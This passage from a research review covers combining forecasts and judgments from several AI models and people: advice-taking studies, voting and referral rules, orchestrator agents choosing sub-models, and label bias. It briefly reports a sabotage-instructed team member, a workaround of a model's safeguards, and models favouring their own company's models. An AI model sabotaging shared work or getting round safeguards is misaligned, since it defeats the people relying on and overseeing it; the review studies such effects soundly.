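| Company forecast set to offset the personal AI's | 24.9 | 0 |
| Company forecast not adjusted | 30.3 | 25.0 |

Participants would have been more accurate in both kinds of round if they had averaged the two AI forecasts and dropped their own. Using the earlier weights, Liu and Sinchaisri estimate that keeping some weight on their own first forecast added about 21 units of error in the adjusted rounds, compared with about 5 from weighting the two AI forecasts unequally. The two contributions can partly cancel, and the calculation would not detect people who switched from one AI to the other. Still, the estimates suggest that the error came more from egocentric discounting, which is also found with human advisers, than from trying to follow the better AI.

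Someone who asks several models before forming a view may behave differently. In Soll and Mannes's experiment on human advice, people averaged more readily when neither estimate was their own. Neither of these two AI experiments provides an equivalent comparison.

People also have to obtain a second opinion before they can use it. In ten further rounds, the company's AI forecast appeared automatically, but participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's forecast. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and a ten-second limit, and in 30% with a ten-character code. Some of this drop came from failed attempts. Tiredness or waning interest may also have contributed, because the longer codes always came later.

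Individual habits mattered more than these averages show. In the two rounds with the four-character code, 28 of the 69 participants never obtained the second AI's forecast, 12 obtained it once and 29 obtained it both times. If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it each time, about 17 would never have obtained it, 34 would have obtained it once and 18 twice. Over all ten rounds, 20 people never obtained it and three always did.

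### Combining judgments by rule

A person who receives advice has to decide when to trust it. A fixed rule avoids this by collecting judgments separately and combining them the same way every time. Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). A person and an AI model judge a case independently, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

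Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets with about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. They simulated the rule with every pair of people who had judged a case without AI advice, then compared the results with the decisions of people who had received advice. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.5 points.

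The difference comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree, about a third of the total:

| Who was right in the disagreement | Share of all cases | Advised person ended up right | Second person was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| First person | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answers, whether or not the AI was right. The second person had no earlier answer to defend and agreed with the AI much more often. Agreeing helped when the AI was right, which it was in most disagreements, and hurt when it was wrong. Based on these rounded averages, the rule gained about 7.8 points from the first row and lost about 4.3 from the second.

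On average, the rule was about as accurate as simply following the AI, which was right in 77% of cases, although the comparison varied between datasets. The person and the AI were both right in about 56% of cases, and the second person settled disagreements correctly in another 21%, for a total of about 77%. The rule did better than people who took advice, and this advantage matters most when the law or an employer requires human judgment.

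The rule amounts to a majority vote of two people and an AI, with the third voter needed only when the first two disagree. If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the accuracy of the rule is:

*h*²(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − (1 − *h*)²)

The first term covers cases where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and the second covers cases where the AI and at least one person are right. This beats the AI alone when:

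(*h*/(1 − *h*))² > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If people are right 70% of the time, the rule beats any AI that is less than about 84% accurate, but picking the AI is better above that level. If people are right only 51% of the time, almost any useful AI is better on its own.

One dataset came close to that last case, with people able to identify fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time while the AI was right 87% of the time. The rule still did better than people who received plain advice, because they gave that advice too little weight. But in some versions of the task, people were also given an explanation or told how accurate the AI was. Across the four datasets with such versions, the rule was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three, all of them on the hotel reviews.

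In Berger and colleagues' model, giving people advice works better than the rule when the AI is much more accurate than they are and they accept most of its recommendations, or when they are good at telling which recommendations are wrong. Otherwise, a second independent judgment is more useful than a chance to reconsider the first.

That second judgment costs money, and the rule needed one in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The comparison group had only one person per case, so part of the rule's advantage may come from the extra labour. Pairing the least accurate third of participants with a highly accurate second person made them about 17 points more accurate than giving them AI advice, but a second person from the least accurate third made results slightly worse than AI advice. An organisation would therefore do best to save its strongest experts for the disputed cases.

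Independence also prevents people from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a worker has read a report that alone would make "yes" 70% likely, and has made an observation that alone would make it 20% likely. If she started from even odds, the two together make "yes" 37% likely, so she should answer "no". An AI that has read only the report then recommends "yes" with 70% confidence. If she treats this as new evidence, her estimate rises to 58% and she switches to the wrong answer.

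*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can make a person less accurate in this way, and that trusting the AI too little can compensate. If the worker gives the AI's log-odds half their proper weight, her estimate is 47% and she correctly stays with "no". Egocentric discounting is therefore not always a mistake when a person and an AI share evidence. The simplest remedy is to find out what the AI has read before weighing its answer.

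### What organisations do

An organisation can use several AI models without combining their answers. It might use one for code and another for customer emails, send each question to the cheapest suitable model, or keep one as a backup. These are all ways of picking one model for a task. To combine answers, it has to ask more than one model the same question and use all the responses.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, examines usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers models from many companies. Apps there commonly used several models at once, and new models gained users quickly before levelling off within weeks. Fradkin interprets these patterns as a sign that models differ in quality and in what they are suited to. This is consistent with developers assigning different models to different jobs, but the number of models each app uses can't confirm that or rule out averaging.

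The data also come from early 2025 or before, and from developers who had chosen a marketplace built for switching between models. A company that buys one assistant for all its staff may behave quite differently. Records of whether apps send the same question to several models, and what they do with the answers, would be much better evidence on combining models.

Products exist for all of these practices. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) lists OpenRouter, AWS Bedrock and Azure AI Studio as commercial services that provide access to several companies' models, and describes its own software for sending each request to a suitable model. Tsuchiya and Baba mention TeamAI, which sends one prompt to several models and displays the answers side by side. Users must then choose or combine the answers themselves, so they may react to agreement and conflict as the participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment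 did. The existence of these products doesn't show how many organisations use them or how they use them.

Some public bodies routinely average forecasts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, combined 28 COVID-19 models, as described earlier. Those models all forecast the same quantities at the same times, and the outcomes soon became known. Most companies use language models for drafting, searching and coding, where there is often no number to average and no later outcome to score.

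### Reasons to use one model

An organisation that relies on one model may be trying to pick the most accurate one, but it may also have good reasons unrelated to accuracy, most obviously cost. A shop that forecasts sales once a month can ask three models for almost nothing. A company that answers a million customer questions a day would roughly triple its bill by asking three, and would have to wait for the slowest model each time. In the medical test described earlier, a vote of twelve models cost about ten times as much as the best single model and was no more accurate.

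Each added model also needs its own contract, security review and connection to company data. Prompts that work well with one model may need rewriting for another, and an update to any model can change the results. Some of this work is the same however many decisions the models are used for, so it is harder to justify when a company has only a few decisions to improve.

To audit a combined answer, an auditor needs a record of what each model received and returned, which version answered, and how the system weighted the responses. If the weights are equal, the auditor can check the result with simple arithmetic. When a summariser writes one answer from several responses, the result is harder to check because it may be unclear why one response influenced the answer more than another. Auditing is therefore a stronger argument against elaborate combinations than against averaging.

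Accountability is a weaker reason to use only one model. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert can be held legally and ethically responsible for a decision, while an algorithm can't, but this applies equally to a single model. An organisation that consults several models can still make a named person responsible for the final decision and for the rule that combines the advice.

These reasons mean that using one model isn't by itself evidence that an organisation is mistaken about averaging. They don't show why any particular organisation uses one model, since cost, habit or misplaced confidence in a leading model would each lead to the same purchase.

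### When a model is withdrawn

Relying on one model also means depending on its supplier. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on cybersecurity. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either, inside or outside the United States.

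Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government had imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. It approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after its suspension.

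The episode shows that a company can lose a model suddenly, for reasons unrelated to how well it works. It is weaker evidence of the damage from depending on one model, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few customers could have built much around it. The order also covered only Anthropic's two newest models, so a customer could have gone back to an older one. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would be a harder test of that dependence.

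The risk of another withdrawal is hard to judge. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that export controls turned a voluntary government framework into an emerging licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that the administration had still not published the framework, leaving it unclear which models it covers. Customers therefore can't easily tell which of their suppliers it might affect.

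A second supplier protects against this only if the organisation is unlikely to lose access to both at once. Two American companies' newest models could fall under the same order, just as two models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. An older model, a supplier in another country or an open-weight model running on the organisation's own computers would fail for different reasons, though each may be less accurate or create legal problems.

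Using more models can also make it more work to comply with such an order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies may need controls wherever they have built a restricted model into internal tools, AI agents or systems that route prompts. A router could send an employee's request to a restricted model without the employee knowing, so the company would need a way to block that route.

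A company can protect itself against a model being withdrawn by having access to a second one, without averaging the two. It can use one model every day and test a backup every few months on its own tasks. Averaging does make the loss of one model less disruptive. If three equally good models typically miss by 10 units and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average typically misses by 8.2. Losing one raises this to 8.7, and the company can still average the remaining two with equal weights. Learned weights would need refitting, because a weight that offset the missing model's errors may make the remaining models' combined forecast worse.

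## What AI agents do when they rely on other models

An orchestrator is an AI agent that assigns work to other models and uses their answers. It may have to choose which model to ask, weigh answers it has already received, or write one answer from several. A fixed rule could do any of these jobs instead, such as sending every task to the model with the best record, taking the mean of the forecasts, or returning the most common answer. Agents don't always do better than such rules, and how they depart from them depends on the job.

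### Choosing which model to ask

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents delegate to the right model. Eleven models from seven companies worked on research questions, customer-service conversations and software function calls, and could hand part of any task to one of the others. In the baseline condition, they knew only the other models' names. In the other four conditions, they also had profiles of those models' strengths, either in their instructions or available on request.

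For each delegation, the researchers identified the main skill the agent had been using. They then checked whether the agent had chosen the model with the highest pass rate for that skill on earlier tasks.

| What the agents had | Delegations | Sent to the model with the best record |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Profiles based on public claims and rankings, in the instructions | 227 | 7.5% |
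| Profiles written by two AI judges, in the instructions | 233 | 15.5% |
| Pass rates, in the instructions | 250 | 20.8% |
| Pass rates, on request only | 122 | 29.5% |

Choosing at random among ten other models would pick the best one 10% of the time. Pass rates therefore helped, but even in the best condition about 70% of delegations went to a model that wasn't the best. Agents also delegated much less often in that condition, so part of the improvement may come from dropping poor delegations.

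Some of these misses probably did little harm, because the records covered few tasks. One profile gave Claude Opus 4.7 an 82% pass rate on one skill, based on 11 tasks. That figure has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the model ranked first for a skill may not have been the best at it.

Better choices of model didn't lead to better results, and average quality in every condition was within about one percentage point of the baseline. When agents saw only the models' names, they delegated an average of 0.41 times per task on the research questions and 0.02 times in the customer-service conversations, so even perfect choices would have affected few outcomes.

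Gao, Wang and colleagues also estimated how agents would score if a fixed rule handed each whole task to the model with the best record on the task's main skill. Average scores would rise from 41% to 68% on the research questions, from 70% to 85% in customer service and from 54% to 85% on function calls. These are upper limits because they assume the chosen model would repeat its earlier pass rate. Most of the gain would go to weak agents. On the research questions, MiniMax-M2.5 could rise from 17% to 80%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was already at 93%. A user could get much of this improvement by starting with a stronger model.

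Some agents favoured models from their own company. GPT-5.5 delegated to other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though this is based on only 52 delegations. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than expected by chance. Favouring one company's models is sensible if they are the best available, so these figures don't prove bias. But Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that a displayed model name can by itself sway an orchestrator's choice.

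Agents can do better when they see an adviser's past answers. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models had to identify the most reliable of four peers from earlier interactions. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash picked the right peer more than 85% of the time. Small Qwen models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The setting was adversarial, and the peers may have differed more in reliability than leading models usually do.

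An agent that delegates also has to decide whether to check the work. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios that stated how reliable a partner was likely to be and what each mistake or check would cost, so they could calculate the lowest-cost choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made that choice 99.0% of the time, and six other models made it 81% to 93% of the time.

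Those six often paid for tests they didn't need. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where testing a partner cost more than it was worth, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced their expected loss by only 0.046. A program that applied the stated probabilities and costs would have made every decision correctly, but agents seldom have such figures outside an experiment.

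### Weighing ten forecasts

Alur and colleagues tested several ways of using a model to combine ten forecasts of the same event from the AIA Forecaster's agents.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model selects one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Mean of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of the ten | 0.1138 |
| A supervisor searches for evidence on points of disagreement | 0.1125 |

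The forecast the model selected had a Brier score no better than that of a random pick, which scored 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another. This is better evidence that the model couldn't identify the most reliable forecast than how often it selected one of the worst candidates. That happened 7.2% of the time, which Alur and colleagues call striking, but the rate isn't high, since a random pick would be the single worst of ten forecasts 10% of the time.

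Writing a new forecast worked slightly better than selecting an existing one, but not as well as taking the mean. Alur and colleagues concluded from the models' written reasoning that the models gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. People revising their own estimates tend to make the opposite mistake and discount opinions far from their own.

The supervisor identified what the ten agents disagreed about, searched for evidence on those points and made a new forecast. It also rated its confidence that the change was in the right direction. The system used the new forecast only if that confidence was high, and otherwise kept the mean.

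A search can add information that none of the forecasts contains. Suppose five agents give a merger an 80% chance of going through and five give it 40%, because they disagree about whether a court has already approved it. The mean is 60%. If each group is equally likely to be right about the court, and the group that is right has a well-calibrated forecast, the mean has an expected Brier score of 0.24. Looking up the ruling shows which group is right and improves the expected score to 0.20. Fixed weights can't achieve this, because the right weights depend on the ruling.

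The supervisor's forecast was better than all ten original forecasts on 3.8% of questions, compared with 0.6% for the model that wrote its own forecast without searching. An average of the ten can never be better than all of them on a yes-or-no question.

However, unlike that model, the supervisor searched for evidence and fell back on the mean when it wasn't confident. The experiment didn't test the fallback without the search, so part of the improvement may come from keeping the mean on most questions. The supervisor also improved on the mean by only about 1.3%, compared with about 5.6% for Platt scaling on the same benchmark.

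In another experiment, reported in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, Ren and Wang (2025) asked the model Qwen to weight forecasters by their records. They gave it three quarters of past results from the European Central Bank's survey of economic forecasters. Qwen's combined forecasts for one year ahead had about 11% less percentage error than the simple average. For two years ahead, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

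This is weak evidence that Qwen weighted the forecasters well. Ren and Wang also told Qwen to correct for forecasters' slow reactions and to follow recent trends in the data, which a weighted average doesn't do. When they removed any one of the three instructions, the gain fell to 3% or 4% and was no longer statistically significant. The survey began in 1999, so Qwen may also have learned many of the actual figures in training.

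### When the agent already has an answer

People usually give their own first estimate too much weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models can have the opposite problem. They measured how likely a model thought each possible answer was, then showed it an answer from a tool or a user and measured again. If there are only two possible answers, their formula is:

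final log-odds = *w* × first log-odds + effect of the advice

Bayes' rule gives earlier evidence its full weight (*w* = 1), because new evidence doesn't make it any weaker. On arithmetic questions, nine models had values of *w* between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and a source that is right 70% of the time gives the other answer. Under Bayes' rule, the model should still be 79% sure. If *w* is 0.4 and the model weights the advice correctly, it ends up only 51% sure.

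The models more readily adopted answers they had already considered likely, so an adviser that makes the same mistakes as the agent is especially harmful. Often, checking the advice didn't help either. In logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer in a separate test still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence.

Kawada and Kellis also found that the same advice can help weak models and harm strong ones. If a source is right 80% of the time, an agent that always follows it will be too. Following it therefore helps an agent that would have scored 60% alone and harms one that would have scored 90%.

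### Labels and track records

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested how much an adviser's label alone affects the weight a model gives to advice. They asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that one to nine "experts", "friends" or "other LLMs" had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time under every label. The table shows how often the models followed nine advisers who gave the wrong answer.

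| Type of question | Advisers called experts | Advisers called LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Models would have given some of these wrong answers anyway, since they got about 4% to 12% of the reading and reasoning questions wrong without advice. But the difference between the columns comes from the label, because the questions and advice were otherwise the same. Advice labeled as coming from friends had about the same effect as advice labeled as coming from other LLMs.

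In a second experiment, one expert and one LLM gave opposite answers. The models changed their original answer on only 7% of the reading and reasoning questions and 13% of the moral ones. When they changed, they switched to the expert's answer 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question.

The models couldn't know that the experts were right only half the time, because Bajaj and Tiganj didn't show them any track records. Agreement among nine real experts is usually good evidence. The experiments show that models respond to a claim of expertise, but not whether they would keep trusting an expert with a bad record.

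In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) asked GPT-4 to combine two numerical predictions after showing it how far off each source had been in the previous round. They labelled some sources as human and some as machine-learning algorithms, and left others unlabelled. They measured each source's weight, from 0 to 100, by how close GPT-4's final answer was to that source's prediction.

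When both sources had large errors, labeling a source as human reduced its weight by 1.5 points compared with no label. Each additional unit of error in the previous round reduced the weight by about 0.29 points, so the label had about the same effect as five units of error. When both sources had small errors, the label reduced the weight by 1.2 points, slightly less than one unit of error did. The largest penalty in the study was 2.5 points, for a less accurate human listed second.

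In Feng and colleagues' regression, each additional unit of error reduced the weight GPT-4 gave a source slightly more for algorithms than for humans. This doesn't support their conclusion that GPT-4 punished human errors more severely. The evidence does support that GPT-4 gave slightly less weight to sources labelled human, and that it responded to accuracy. However, GPT-4 saw only one past result per source, which is a poor guide to skill.

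GPT-4's stated trust was also an unreliable guide to its behaviour. When errors were large, it reported about the same trust in labelled and unlabelled sources, even though it gave human advice less weight. An organisation can learn more about how an agent uses advice by comparing its answers with the advice than by asking it.

Hiding the labels is a simple remedy for label effects. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), agents that could see who had given each answer leaned mostly towards their peers' answers and more often abandoned their own correct ones. Hiding the identities removed nearly all of this bias. But without names, an agent can't use its advisers' track records, so the system would need to show those separately.

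### Teams that compromise with an expert

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of models can average their members' views when they should follow one member. In one experiment, four models ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the Moon. Only one model, the expert, had the official explanation of each item's value. After four rounds of discussion, the team's error was 79% higher than the expert's would have been alone. When the researchers told the team who the expert was, its error was still 82% higher than the expert's, so failing to identify the expert wasn't the main problem.

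In the transcripts, non-experts proposed rankings halfway between the expert's and their own. Teams that did this more often had larger errors, and teams that deferred to the expert had smaller ones. These are correlations, and this part of the study used two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

The results on standard AI benchmarks were not as bad. For each question, the researchers told the team which member was likely to know the most about it, and they picked a model that had answered correctly if there was one.

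| Benchmark | Best single model | Team told whom to trust | Always following the named model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 86.5% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 78.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Expert-level reasoning (HLE) | 29.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

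The informed teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, though each benchmark had only 100 questions. The teams also had a hint that named a model, and producing that hint depended on knowing the correct answers. Always adopting the named model's answer would have used the hint better on every benchmark.

Pappu and colleagues report losses of up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is", but that figure comes from teams that weren't told. Those teams scored 28.0% on the expert-level reasoning questions. Teams that were told scored 36.0%, which was 24% below what the rule would have achieved.

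One benefit of compromise was that the team's result got only slightly worse when the researchers instructed one member to sabotage the ranking. A team that always followed one member would have no protection if that member were the saboteur.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 800 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B, with 764 people in a game about risk. Players chose how far to venture, and going farther offered a larger reward but a greater chance of being caught by a predator. They played alone and then in pairs, with each pair's final position midway between the two players' choices.

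Agents moved towards their partners, as people did, but for different reasons. In a model fitted to their choices, agents gave their partner's outcome a weight of 0.21, compared with 0.34 for people. People also tended to respond when a partner had just moved closer, but agents showed no detectable response. Cautious agents moved more than bold ones, the reverse of the human pattern.

The game measured willingness to accommodate a partner's taste for risk, not the ability to use advice to find a correct answer. The rules also averaged the two choices automatically. The experiment therefore shows that different behaviour can lead to similar compromises, but it doesn't show whether agents understand the benefits of averaging.

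### Writing one answer from several

When the task is to write a report or fill in a large table, an orchestrator has to decide what to keep from each response and how to fit it together. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestrators on eight kinds of task, including survey articles and tables of facts from the web. The orchestrators had to create sub-agents to do the work rather than do it themselves. An AI judge rated how well each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining the results received the lowest ratings overall.

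GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator, but it scored only 38.7% on the web tables. The best of the small models available as sub-agents scored 8.1% working alone. This comparison doesn't show how much orchestration added, because GPT-5.4 is much stronger than those models and the researchers didn't test it alone. They also didn't test a fixed rule, such as filling each cell with the sub-agents' most common answer.

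A written synthesis can keep a good point that only one model made, which a majority vote would discard. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) measured how often this happens when three models answer the same research question. The Council first records which parts of each response to use, then writes the answer. Its answers met only 51.1% of the scoring criteria that exactly one response had met, compared with 43.7% when a model merged the responses directly.

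Voting also fails when the right answer is in the minority. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model to read several solutions and write a final one, so that it can use their reasoning as well as their conclusions. The gain over voting depends heavily on which model writes the final solution, as the earlier tests of summarizers showed.

When models give numerical answers, a synthesis of them should be compared with their mean. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) studied teams built from 13 open models. On tasks with one right answer, mixed teams did better than their average member but not their best. On Fermi problems, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel, a team of five small models did better than each of its members.

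### Whether agents chase the expert

Chasing the expert means picking the adviser who seems best when averaging would be more accurate. An experiment can show this only if agents have some evidence about their advisers, are free to average the advice, and would be more accurate if they did. None of these studies clearly meets all three conditions.

The AIA Forecaster's selection test is the closest parallel to the students who followed single economists, because picking was clearly less accurate than averaging. But Alur and colleagues instructed the model to pick, so the test shows only that it picked badly, whereas the students could have chosen the average and usually didn't. In DecisionBench, agents chose which model to give work to and had no set of estimates to average.

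The "expert" experiments show conformity and label bias. In the first experiment, all the advisers agreed, so the results can't show whether an agent followed one adviser or their average. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 could have averaged the predictions, and it did respond to past errors. But they report average effects on the weights it gave the predictions, which don't show how often it adopted one prediction outright.

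Pappu and colleagues' ranking teams made the opposite mistake to chasing by relying too little on their expert. One member knew far more than the others and the team knew who it was, which is when picking should work best. Groups of people in comparable experiments usually do as well as their expert once they know who it is. Agents may therefore differ from people both when they should average and when they should pick.

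A direct test could adapt the experiment with economists. Agents and people would see the same advisers' past forecasts and errors over many rounds, then choose one adviser, any subset or all of them. Researchers should simulate the advisers, because a model's training data may already include real interest rates. Simulation would also let researchers control how accurate the advisers are and how often they make the same mistakes.

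In the earlier example of two advisers who typically miss by 10 and 15 units, averaging is more accurate if their errors are unrelated. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, picking is more accurate as long as the agent can usually tell which adviser is better. Ten rounds of results would be enough, because the better adviser would have the better record about nine times in ten. An agent that chases experts would pick in both cases, and one that always compromises would average in both. An agent that understood the trade-off would average in the first case and pick in the second.

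The researchers could then swap labels such as "expert" between the advisers without changing their records. An agent whose choice followed the label would be showing label bias. They could also ask half the agents for their own estimate first, to see whether this changes how they use advice, as it does with people. They could let agents answer with any number and examine each answer separately, to tell an agent that averages every time from one that switches between advisers.

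## Agreement, disagreement and decisions where one error costs more

The Brier score penalises a forecast equally for being ten points above the right probability or ten points below it. For a hospital that checks prescriptions, underestimating the risk of a drug interaction may be much worse than overestimating it, because a missed interaction can kill a patient while a false alarm usually only delays treatment. The method of combining models that gives the most accurate forecasts may therefore not lead to the best decisions.

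### The action threshold

Suppose the hospital can either stop a prescription or allow it. Stopping a safe prescription is a false alarm, which costs *F*, and allowing a dangerous one is a miss, which costs *M*. If the probability of harm is *p*, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and allowing has an expected cost of *pM*. Stopping is cheaper when:

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient. The rule can also be used to work out from someone's choices how they weigh the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

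If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for raising an alarm is 1/20, or 5%. Suppose three models estimate the chance of a dangerous interaction at 2%, 3% and 40%, and the model that gave 2% has the best record.

| Forecast used | Probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15% | stop |
| Mean of the log-odds | 7% | stop |
| Median | 3% | allow |
| Model with the best record | 2% | allow |

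The hospital can justify stopping even if it has very little trust in the third model. The other two forecasts average 2.5%, so giving the 40% forecast a weight of 7% brings the combined probability up to the threshold. The median would be the same whether the third forecast were 4% or 99%.

Extremizing could reverse the decision. With *a* = 2, the usual rule turns the mean of 15% into 3%, even though 15% is already a strong warning if only 1% of prescriptions are dangerous.

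A less accurate model can also lead to better decisions. Suppose a group of prescriptions has an 8% risk of harm, and one model predicts 4% while another predicts 20%. The first model has the better expected Brier score (0.075 against 0.088), but it leads the hospital to allow all the prescriptions, with an expected loss equivalent to 1.52 false alarms each. The second leads the hospital to stop them all, which reduces the expected loss to 0.92. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a real model that underestimated the risk of prostate cancer. As a result, using it to choose men for biopsies was worse than giving a biopsy to every man at elevated risk.

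A threshold can also stop working when the cases change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system for reading mammograms needed a new threshold after a trial at 12 sites, because the cases there differed from the earlier data.

### Majority vote, veto and referral

The hospital could instead turn each model's forecast into a vote. At a threshold of 5%, two of the three votes are to allow the prescription and one is to stop it. A majority rule would allow it. A veto rule would block it, because one vote is enough to stop a prescription. A referral rule would send it to a pharmacist because the votes are split.

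Letting any one model veto a prescription protects against dangers that only one model detects, but it also raises the rate of false alarms. If three independent models each flag 5% of safe prescriptions, at least one of them flags 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With ten models, this rises to about 40%.

Suppose that 2% of prescriptions are dangerous and that each model catches 80% of those. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 prescriptions if a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a miss counts as a loss of 19, and the pharmacist always decides correctly.

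| Rule | Dangerous ones missed | Safe ones stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 4.0 | 49 | 125 |
| Majority of three | 2.1 | 7 | 47 |
| Stop if any model objects | 0.2 | 140 | 143 |
| Refer if the models disagree | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3, plus 149 reviews |

Even with misses weighted this heavily, the veto produces three times the loss of the majority vote. It would do better than the majority vote only if more than about 7% of prescriptions were dangerous. Referral produces the least loss of any rule if each review counts as less than about 0.29 of a false alarm.

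The comparison changes if the models miss most of the dangerous prescriptions. If each caught only 40%, a majority vote would catch 35% and the veto 78%. The veto would then cost 222 and the majority vote 253. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) gives a general rule for large groups of independent voters. The share of votes needed to act should lie between each voter's false-alarm rate and its detection rate. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a simple majority satisfies this rule if the detection rate is 80%, but not if it is 40%.

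These calculations assume that the models' errors are independent. If the three models always made the same mistakes, every rule would perform like a single model, and the pharmacist would never receive a case.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, acting on a second radiologist's objections raised the number of cancers found per 1,000 breast screens from 6.2 to 7.0 and the number of false positives from 23.4 to 28.7. Of the 612 extra women recalled, 82 had cancer. Leaving aside the cost of the second reading, those recalls were worthwhile if a missed cancer is at least 6.5 times as harmful as an unnecessary recall.

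Breast cancer screening programmes differ in how they handle disagreement between readers. The programme in Córdoba, Spain, recalls a woman if any reader wants to, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. The European standard is to ask a third reader to settle disagreements. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites evidence that this reduces recalls with little loss of detected cancers.

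Pooling several opinions can reduce false negatives and false positives at the same time. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, groups of radiologists had more true positives and fewer false positives than their best member under each of the three pooling rules tested. Beyond about nine radiologists, each extra one added little.

### When people stop listening to objections

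Frequent false alarms can also lead clinicians to ignore correct ones, an effect the table leaves out. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that clinicians override up to 90% of drug-interaction alerts. Overriding can become a habit, so clinicians miss the alerts that matter, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. If staff can override a veto that stops 14% of safe prescriptions, it could therefore prevent less harm than its detection rate suggests.

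Language models may be especially prone to false alarms. The review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* describes a study in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often reported drug interactions that weren't in the reference standard.

A model may also object because of a gap in its knowledge. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examined 1,995 false alarms that models raised when reviewing another model's work. It attributed 187 of them to the reviewer's training data, and in 136 of those, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. These counts are approximate because they come from an unvalidated keyword search.

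Hospitals can limit the problem by making only some objections binding, but objections that staff can ignore offer much less protection. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1.0%. The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so the differences don't come only from how binding the alerts were.

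### Averaging beliefs before choosing an action

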